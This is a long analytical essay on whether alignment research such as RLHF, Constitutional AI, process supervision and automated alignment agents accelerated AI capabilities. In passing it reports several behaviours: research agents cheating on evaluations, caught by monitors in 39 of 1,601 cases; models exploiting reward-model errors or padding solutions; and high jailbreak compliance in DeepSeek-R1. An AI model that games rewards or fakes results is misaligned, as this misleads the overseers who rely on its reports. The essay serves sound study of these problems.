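Other people were also making language models larger. GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who didn't need a safety argument to continue. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, a year after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and three months before GPT-3. Microsoft's model was 11 times the size of GPT-2. If models had grown at the same rate for another year, some company would have built one about the size of GPT-3 in early 2021, eight or nine months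 after OpenAI did.

The real gap might have been longer, because GPT-2 had helped to set that pace. Few people then believed that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Amodei argued for the idea in a long document in about 2018 but never released it. Jan Leike made a similar case to DeepMind's safety team in 2019, predicting AGI in about six years. Ngo remembers that almost nobody else there was sympathetic except Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. If safety-minded people were unusually quick to see the promise of scaling, losing them would have slowed the field more than losing the same number of other researchers.

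A gap of several months to two years seems a reasonable guess. It would not have delayed dangerous AI by the same amount, because chips were getting cheaper and a late starter could have caught up quickly. Still, a fraction of that gap is more than the one to four weeks that Christiano attributed to ChatGPT, which supports his view of which case is stronger.

Some people at DeepMind also defended building larger language models by arguing that they were a safer route to AGI than agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Sam Marks, replying to Ngo, agrees. Today's models write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read, and they are useful for loosely defined work such as investigating how another AI behaved. Both advantages probably owe a lot to training on human text, so a descendant of the Gaia agents might have had neither.

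Ngo doubts that people who made this argument meant it. He argues that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet alignment researchers at all three leading companies built language models and then applied RLHF to them. He also thinks language models turned out to be a crucial bottleneck, so speeding up their development directly advanced AI. His first point bears more on motives than on whether the argument is right. Even if Marks is right about the route, starting early could still have done more harm than good.

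### Amodei's account of the choice

Amodei told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 made him confident in scaling. The model translated an English sentence into French after being shown five example translations.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes whether to work on AI at all as a "basic, haunting question". He concluded that the danger depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. This led him to found Anthropic and pursue what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and shows that caution can pay. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

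He admits that although the strategy works best for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in dealing with this tension over six years, but that its record supports the strategy overall. He adds in a footnote that a company can still push others to do better without being in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for trying to take the lead.

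OpenAI's history is a bad precedent for relying on a careful leader. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several of the people behind the scaling laws and GPT-3, while OpenAI kept the model and its lead. Ngo complains that Amodei, by racing for OpenAI, did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing for Anthropic.

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that current models offer almost endless insight, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

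The comparison with bacteria would apply to GPT-3 too. If the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth slowing down for, the argument that safety researchers urgently needed a bigger model in 2019 looks poor. One could still argue that GPT-3 was a necessary step toward models worth studying, and that delaying it would have wasted time. Christiano makes a similar argument about the years before ChatGPT. But the comparison with bacteria goes too far, because in its 2020 work on summaries OpenAI measured over-optimization in models far smaller than GPT-3.

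Two of the three steps in Amodei's plan for slowing down require agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. Early scaling may also have made that agreement harder to reach, because every company that GPT-3 drew into the race is one more that has to agree.

His leading position also affects how people hear him, since a leader who proposes a slower pace may stand to gain from it even if he is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial pressure but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

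The voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken so far would recover little time. One is an experiment in waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks would delay it by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If GPT-3 brought dangerous AI forward by even two months, these measures could make up for it only if a week with today's models is worth much more than a week in 2020, as Amodei and Christiano both believe.

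## AI feedback and step-by-step supervision as two later cases

An early Anthropic paper tested part of Amodei's bet that caution can be an advantage. It examined whether training an assistant to be helpful and harmless makes it worse at other things. A year later, researchers at OpenAI claimed a negative alignment tax for a different method, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Both groups reported models that were more capable as well as safer, which made their methods obvious candidates for a large capability externality.

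### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used RLHF on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary writing and questions and picked the better reply, while others tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful one.

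The effect on standard tests depended on model size. Models below about 10 billion parameters got worse on a wide range of tests, which is an alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about level when it did. Bai and colleagues called this improvement an "alignment bonus". They had collected the feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may simply have suited large models better.

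The bonus looks more like a gain in usefulness than in underlying ability. RLHF added little once the prompt included worked examples, which show a model what the user wants. Programming followed the same pattern. RLHF made the largest model somewhat better at writing Python functions, even though the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code, but putting a couple of examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

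Model size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI saw losses in a 175-billion-parameter model until it mixed pre-training back in. RLHF alone lowered the HellaSwag score of OpenAI's model but raised that of Anthropic's. The two companies used different prompts and mostly different tests. Anthropic's tests were largely multiple-choice, while OpenAI's biggest losses were in reading comprehension and translation. A developer who hopes to report a negative alignment tax has some freedom to choose what to measure.

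Training for harmlessness did make the model less helpful. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred a model trained only to be helpful. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind, and at an early stage the assistant recommended therapy to anyone who mentioned being upset. Refusing is easy to learn, and crowdworkers had marked only the worst replies to harmful requests, so the data didn't show what a good reply looked like. The "bonus" therefore came mostly from the helpfulness training, which any company would want anyway.

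Bai and colleagues wrote that they expected aligned models to be more user-friendly and easier to deploy than raw ones, and saw "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". They thereby conceded the critics' factual point that alignment training makes a better product, though this is also what advocates of competitive alignment hoped to hear. Anthropic published its helpfulness data first and promised the harmlessness data for later, so outsiders began with the data that makes an assistant useful.

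The paper gave safety researchers another reason to work with large models, because anyone who had studied only small ones would have concluded that the alignment tax is high.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make training for harmlessness cheaper by having a model do most of the judging. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles and collected no human labels about harm.

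The first stage starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complies. They then ask it to criticize its answer against a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the wifi case, the assistant raises privacy and the law in its critique, and advises against the plan in its new answer.

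The model goes through this cycle four times for each of 182,831 requests. People wrote 42,496 of the requests, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh pre-trained model on all 731,324 rewritten answers, together with helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference for large models. The researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

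In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another language model receives the conversation, one of the principles and both answers, and chooses between the answers in a multiple-choice format. If it gives answer A a probability of 70%, the label is 0.7. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then proceed as in ordinary RLHF.

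With a fractional label q, the usual loss for a reward model becomes

loss = −q ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) ln σ(r_B − r_A)

and is smallest when r_A − r_B = ln[q/(1 − q)]. A label of 0.99 therefore pushes the two scores about 4.6 points apart, while a label of 0.6 pushes them only 0.4 apart. The difference mattered because the judging model became nearly certain of its choice whenever it wrote out its reasoning first. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers forced every such probability into the range from 40% to 60%.

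Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the models, making 10,274 judgments of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. They judged the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. The constitutional models almost never dodged a question, and explained their objections instead. But after too much training, they lectured users or added stock assurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

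The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasion when the older human labels were collected, so the models trained on those labels had learned to evade, which now counted against them. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed much of the gap, but they would have cost more.

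### Cheap labels for any purpose

The procedure works the same way whatever the principles are about. If a human comparison cost $1 and an AI comparison cost one cent (both invented prices), 182,831 comparisons would cost about $183,000 from people and $1,800 from a model. A company using human comparisons that changes how it wants its assistant to behave has to pay for them again, write new instructions, and retrain its labelers. With AI feedback, it rewrites a page of principles and runs the program overnight.

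Anthropic wanted this flexibility, and one of its four stated motives was to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed. Bai and colleagues expected the method to work for tone, writing style or personality. They admitted that making a model's behaviour easier to control also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The first stage may be especially easy for others to copy, because it needs no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also worried that developers who need less human feedback might release systems that hardly anyone has watched in use.

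*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a detailed example of how other developers use AI feedback. It describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with weights that anyone can download. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because AI judges tend to favour one position. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs with a small difference, leaving 66,000.

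Anthropic had used AI labels for harm and kept human labels for helpfulness, whereas DeepSeek used AI labels for helpfulness, the quality that sells an assistant. In the final round of training, which included a reward based on these labels, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on a similar test, Arena-Hard. However, V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own instructions, so part of the second gain may only reflect R1 learning what that kind of judge prefers. DeepSeek limited the preference reward to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because with more steps the model began to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

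One company's recipe shows that by 2025 a developer outside the safety community was using the technique for an ordinary commercial purpose, though it doesn't show how much of the industry works this way. Even so, Anthropic's counterfactual impact is probably small. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI had already used a large reward model in place of human labelers in 2022 to study over-optimization cheaply. Once models could judge answers nearly as well as crowdworkers, the saving was hard to overlook. Anthropic's more distinctive contribution, putting the goals in a short list that outsiders can read, has much less commercial value.

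### Rewarding each step

OpenAI used mathematics to test a different safety idea. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, for instance when two errors cancel. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, rewards that reasoning too. Process supervision instead gives feedback on every step.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer, using GPT-4 before any RLHF. Its co-authors included Jan Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. Human labelers read the model's solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

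The process reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give an otherwise good solution a low score. The competing outcome reward model was trained only on whether a solution ended in the right answer.

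For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions, had a reward model pick one, and checked that solution's final answer. The process model's pick was right 78.2% of the time, more often than the outcome model's pick or a majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The process model also did better when choosing among 100 solutions per problem on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

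| Exam | Problems | Outcome model | Process model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used the large process model to provide the labels. Process supervision again did better, at every amount of data. An earlier DeepMind study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, had found the two methods about equal in final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to their much larger supply of step labels.

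"Let's Verify Step by Step" argued that process supervision is also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved rather than using good outcomes as a stand-in for good behaviour. Since it improved accuracy as well, the paper concluded that it "incurs a negative alignment tax". The researchers hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt it, but said nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

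The claim leaves out the labour of labelling. A program can check the final answer to a MATH problem with almost no human effort, but people had to read the steps. Counting that labour, the method's alignment tax may have been positive. Lightman and colleagues expected the difference in labour to shrink in fields where final answers are hard to check, since a person would have to look for mistakes either way.

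Their experiment also tested only one use of a reward model, choosing among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They called such training a natural next step, but the method had trouble when it was later tried.

### DeepSeek's reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers usually use reinforcement learning to train it to do this well. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. If such models had depended mainly on process supervision, a safety-motivated method would be partly responsible for one of the largest jumps in AI capabilities since GPT-3.

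DeepSeek got there without it. For R1-Zero, the experimental version that came before R1, DeepSeek rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format. It had the model write 16 answers to each question and compared every reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The signal is crude because good steps in a failed solution are penalized too, but the errors tend to average out over enough attempts.

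R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches without human examples.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model in training learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs retraining. The company warned that its failure didn't prove the approach unworkable. It also found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman's team had used them for, so the two results are compatible.

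Process supervision as OpenAI tested it may discourage self-correction, the most useful habit that R1-Zero learned. If a model made a mistake, noticed it and recovered, OpenAI's labelers would have stopped at the mistake, and the product formula would have kept the solution's score low even if it ended well. A final-answer reward gives full credit for the recovery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that rewards for each step would have prevented self-correction from emerging. This explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't test it directly.

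Other researchers have fixed some of the faults. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on step rewards learned to write nonsense or pad their solutions with unnecessary steps. Limiting the rewards in two ways reduced the problem, at least in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Labels have also become cheaper. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a family of methods that replace human labelers with sampling. A model finishes a partial solution many times, and a program counts how often the result is right. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the last step of the partial solution gets a score of 0.75. A high score therefore means that a step tends to lead to the right answer, not that a person has approved the reasoning. The safety argument for process supervision depended on that approval, so the automated methods lose much of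 what made process supervision attractive to alignment researchers.

DeepSeek's results also support part of the original warning about rewarding outcomes alone. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, a small alignment tax on legible reasoning. R1 was also less safe than V3, which shares its base model. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's test questions, compared with 17.6% for V3. When the questions included jailbreak attempts, the rates were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. Process supervision might not have prevented this, since the tests measured the models' answers to users, not their reasoning.

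### OpenAI's own reasoning models

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o1, so step rewards may have played a role. The overlap in personnel is much clearer. Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on a team called MathGen, teaching models to solve competition problems. The team later contributed to o1. Giambattista Parascandolo, who helped build o1, had also helped assemble the mathematical text used for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Alexander Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he had been on MathGen too.

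The o1 researchers themselves credit reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Parascandolo traces the idea to experiments with GPT-3 in 2021. When asked for the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, at 7 kilograms each, GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms. When told to think first, it worked through the sum and got 322. Such prompting was unreliable, and people rarely write down their private reasoning for a model to imitate. The solution was to "have the model develop its own way of reasoning by doing RL". Having humans approve each step would fit awkwardly with that aim, though it would be possible.

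Success was not obvious in advance. Noam Brown, another of the researchers behind o1, told Sequoia Capital that the model followed years of work, much of which "didn't actually pan out". Lightman said in the same interview that he had begun with less conviction than Brown. Process supervision could have been either a useful step or a dead end.

The MathGen researchers would probably have worked on mathematics even without a safety argument, because OpenAI wanted models that could reason. *Let's Verify Step by Step* may still have helped indirectly by showing that a fixed model could solve many more problems if it used more computing power on each, and by giving the field a standard test of 500 problems. R1 solved 97.3% of the same problems with one attempt each, well above the 78.2% that OpenAI had reached with 1,860 attempts per problem. But V3 already scored 90.2% without R1's reasoning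 training, so most of the difference comes from a better starting model.

DeepSeek is only a partly independent check on this, because it published R1 four months after OpenAI announced that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced a strong reasoning model, o1, and knowing that something works makes it much easier to find. To rule out that the base model had learned from o1's outputs, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. This shows that the method didn't need OpenAI's data, though DeepSeek might not have tried it so soon without OpenAI's example.

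### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some researchers think results like these should change how the field chooses its projects. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the old expectation, that safe AI would always cost more than unsafe AI, looks less and less likely. In a survey it cites of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are incompatible. Like earlier advocates of competitive alignment, proponents of a negative alignment tax want methods that companies would adopt out of self-interest.

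*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* adds that companies can only choose among the options they know about. A researcher who finds a safer method that is also profitable (a "windfall") can therefore change what companies do without regulation. The essay measures an alignment tax by its effect on a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months.

One critic returned to the objection that RLHF hides deeper failures and concluded that RLHF's true alignment tax is large and positive. A survey of alignment researchers can't settle this disagreement, because none of them has measured the consequences in dispute.

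A more useful distinction from the same discussion is between techniques that can improve either safety or capability, depending on how a developer applies them, and techniques that inherently improve both. Only the second kind improves safety when a company adopts it purely for profit. AI feedback is the first kind, because a developer can write any principles it likes. Process supervision with human labels looked like the second kind, but replacing the labelers with sampling moved it toward the first.

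Whether an alignment method has a negative tax also depends on the alternative. In 2023, process supervision beat an outcome reward model at choosing among finished solutions. By 2025, the alternative was large-scale reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers, and DeepSeek judged that step rewards weren't worth the overhead. Process supervision was as good as before, but easy checking and better base models had made the alternative much stronger.

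A reader of the paper in May 2023 could easily have misjudged its effects on both capabilities and safety. From the same accuracy figures, a critic might have expected it to speed up reasoning models, and a supporter might have expected companies to adopt it and become safer as a result. In the simple model, a method that developers don't use adds almost nothing to *c* and very little to *a*. The early results for AI feedback were misleading in another way, because they measured harmlessness and DeepSeek later used the technique for helpfulness. The price of a label and the range of goals the technique could serve were a better guide to how it would be used than any of Anthropic's test scores.

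The verdict on process supervision may be premature. Final-answer rewards work best where a program can check the answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning as an open challenge on tasks without a reliable check. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the Olympiad result partly to general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. If those techniques turn out to involve judging the reasoning as well as the result, OpenAI's 2023 experiment will look more influential than it does now.

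## Automated alignment researchers

In Constitutional AI, a model replaced human labelers in judging answers. OpenAI planned to have AI take over much of the researchers' work as well. In August 2022 the company said it would train AI systems with human feedback, use them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually have them do alignment research better and faster than people can. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever started a team there called Superalignment, whose first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since published two tests of automated alignment research.

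The argument for automated alignment researchers is that if AI speeds up work on capabilities, human alignment researchers will fall behind unless AI speeds up their work too. The plan needed only a system good enough to align a somewhat stronger successor, which would then do the same for the next one, so it didn't require a permanent solution to alignment.

### One agent, two uses

One objection to automating alignment research is that an agent able to run alignment experiments can also run capability experiments. Proposing a training method, writing the code and interpreting the results take much the same skills whatever the goal, and companies have stronger commercial reasons to work on capabilities than on alignment. By one estimate from early 2023, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that doubled every researcher's output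 would not have changed the ratio of alignment work to capability work.

The plan also gives companies a reason to build stronger assistants. If the current model doubles the speed of alignment research, a slightly larger one might triple it, and so on. Safety researchers at OpenAI had already argued for larger language models in 2019 because their methods required them. In its 2022 statement, OpenAI conceded that even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous if it wasn't properly aligned.

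Defenders reply that companies will build research agents anyway because they are valuable, so what matters is how much of the agents' work goes to safety. This reply is stronger now than in 2022, since safety researchers can use agents that companies have already built to sell. But it doesn't excuse researchers who help build more capable agents because they think alignment needs them.

Speeding up capabilities and alignment research equally would still help somewhat. In the simple model's invented example, dangerous capability is 120 months away and adequate alignment is 132 months away, a shortfall of 12 months. Doubling both speeds halves the shortfall to 6 months, but tripling the speed of capabilities research while only doubling that of alignment research widens it to 26 months.

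### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic published its first test of automated alignment researchers in April 2026. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than they are. As The Decoder explains, a score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that the strong model reached its full capability. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between those two levels, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), and also found ways to cheat. According to The Decoder's headline, the results "vanished in production".

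The second study, from August 2026, is broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

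For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. On each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

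Between three and five safety benchmarks counted toward the score. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved.

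The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a safety benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a test in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns.

That transfer seems to depend on having several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. A company that automates this work with a narrow set of tests could easily end up with a model that passes the tests but is no safer.

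### The cost in capability

The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged general capability, which it measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. But these tests were small, so a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator rejected the method. The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

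Chen and colleagues note that each drop is within its margin of error, but if rises and drops were equally likely, the chance of ten drops in a row would be 1 in 1,024. The results aren't fully independent, because some share a model and all share the same questions. Even so, a real loss is the most likely explanation.

So these methods probably carried a positive alignment tax by weakening the ability that RLHF had improved most and that made chatbots worth selling. The safety gains themselves therefore seem unlikely to create a large capability externality, but the research system that found them is more likely to.

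### Twenty-eight human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, all of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

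Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans submitted a written proposal and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. A fairer comparison would have let the humans run experiments too. Chen and colleagues also suggest that researchers at the leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

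The difference in cost is easier to believe. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours costs $128, excluding the chips, while an idea that takes a researcher eight hours costs $1,200.

Starting from human ideas didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with a human proposal did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. For problems like these, with a large literature and a clear score, experienced researchers may have little to add beyond choosing what to measure.

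In an experiment closer to OpenAI's original plan, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri-based alignment score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. On this measure, a small, cheap data set achieved much of what Anthropic's full alignment process did.

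### What is specific to safety

The only safety-specific parts of the system are the benchmarks, the fault description that each agent received, and the Petri scenarios. The literature survey, shared forum, leaderboard, training budget and evaluator would work just as well for an agent trying to raise a mathematics score. The capability check would need little change, since a company improving a model's mathematics also wants to know whether the model's writing has got worse.

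The agents' techniques were also general. On power seeking, 95% of methods used preference optimization, mostly the simplified alternative to RLHF from 2023. On sycophancy, the largest gains came from having the model learn from a corrected copy of itself, a technique that isn't specific to sycophancy.

The precautions against cheating would also help a company automating capabilities research, where an agent that fakes its results wastes time on expensive chips. One monitor read each method's code before training, and another scanned the agents' full records afterwards. The second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often an agent retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

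The study is still not a large contribution to capabilities, because having agents propose changes, test them and keep the best is an obvious idea that companies with a research agent could easily have had without Chen and colleagues. The larger commercial effect may come from faster alignment. If 2,400 examples can replace months of work, a company can release its next model sooner, which Critch worried about in 2020.

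The study's agents could improve only what a benchmark or an automated audit could measure, and some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for such tests to exist. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only during days of independent work, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". If so, using the same agents for both kinds of research would speed up capabilities more than alignment.

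### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, with anything from 1.5 to 2.8 inside the 95% confidence interval. METR measured it on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

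Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck holding back progress, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

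Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

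A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute, growing at a rate k, and from better software, growing at a rate s. If total growth doubles while k stays the same, software has to improve faster by a factor of

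(2(k + s) − k) / s = 2 + k/s

If compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as software, the factor is 2.5 to 3, which is Cotra's range. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra settles on about 10 times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a similar boost of roughly 12-fold.

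When labour becomes ten times as plentiful and computing power doesn't, work that needs few chips should gain most. This could favour alignment in one respect, because some alignment research is mainly reasoning and argument. But the results of that research are also the hardest to check, and the Anthropic study avoided it.

### Choosing experiments

Cheap labour helps less if it wastes chips on poor experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one chip. A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it reaches in 20 hours a score that the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach.

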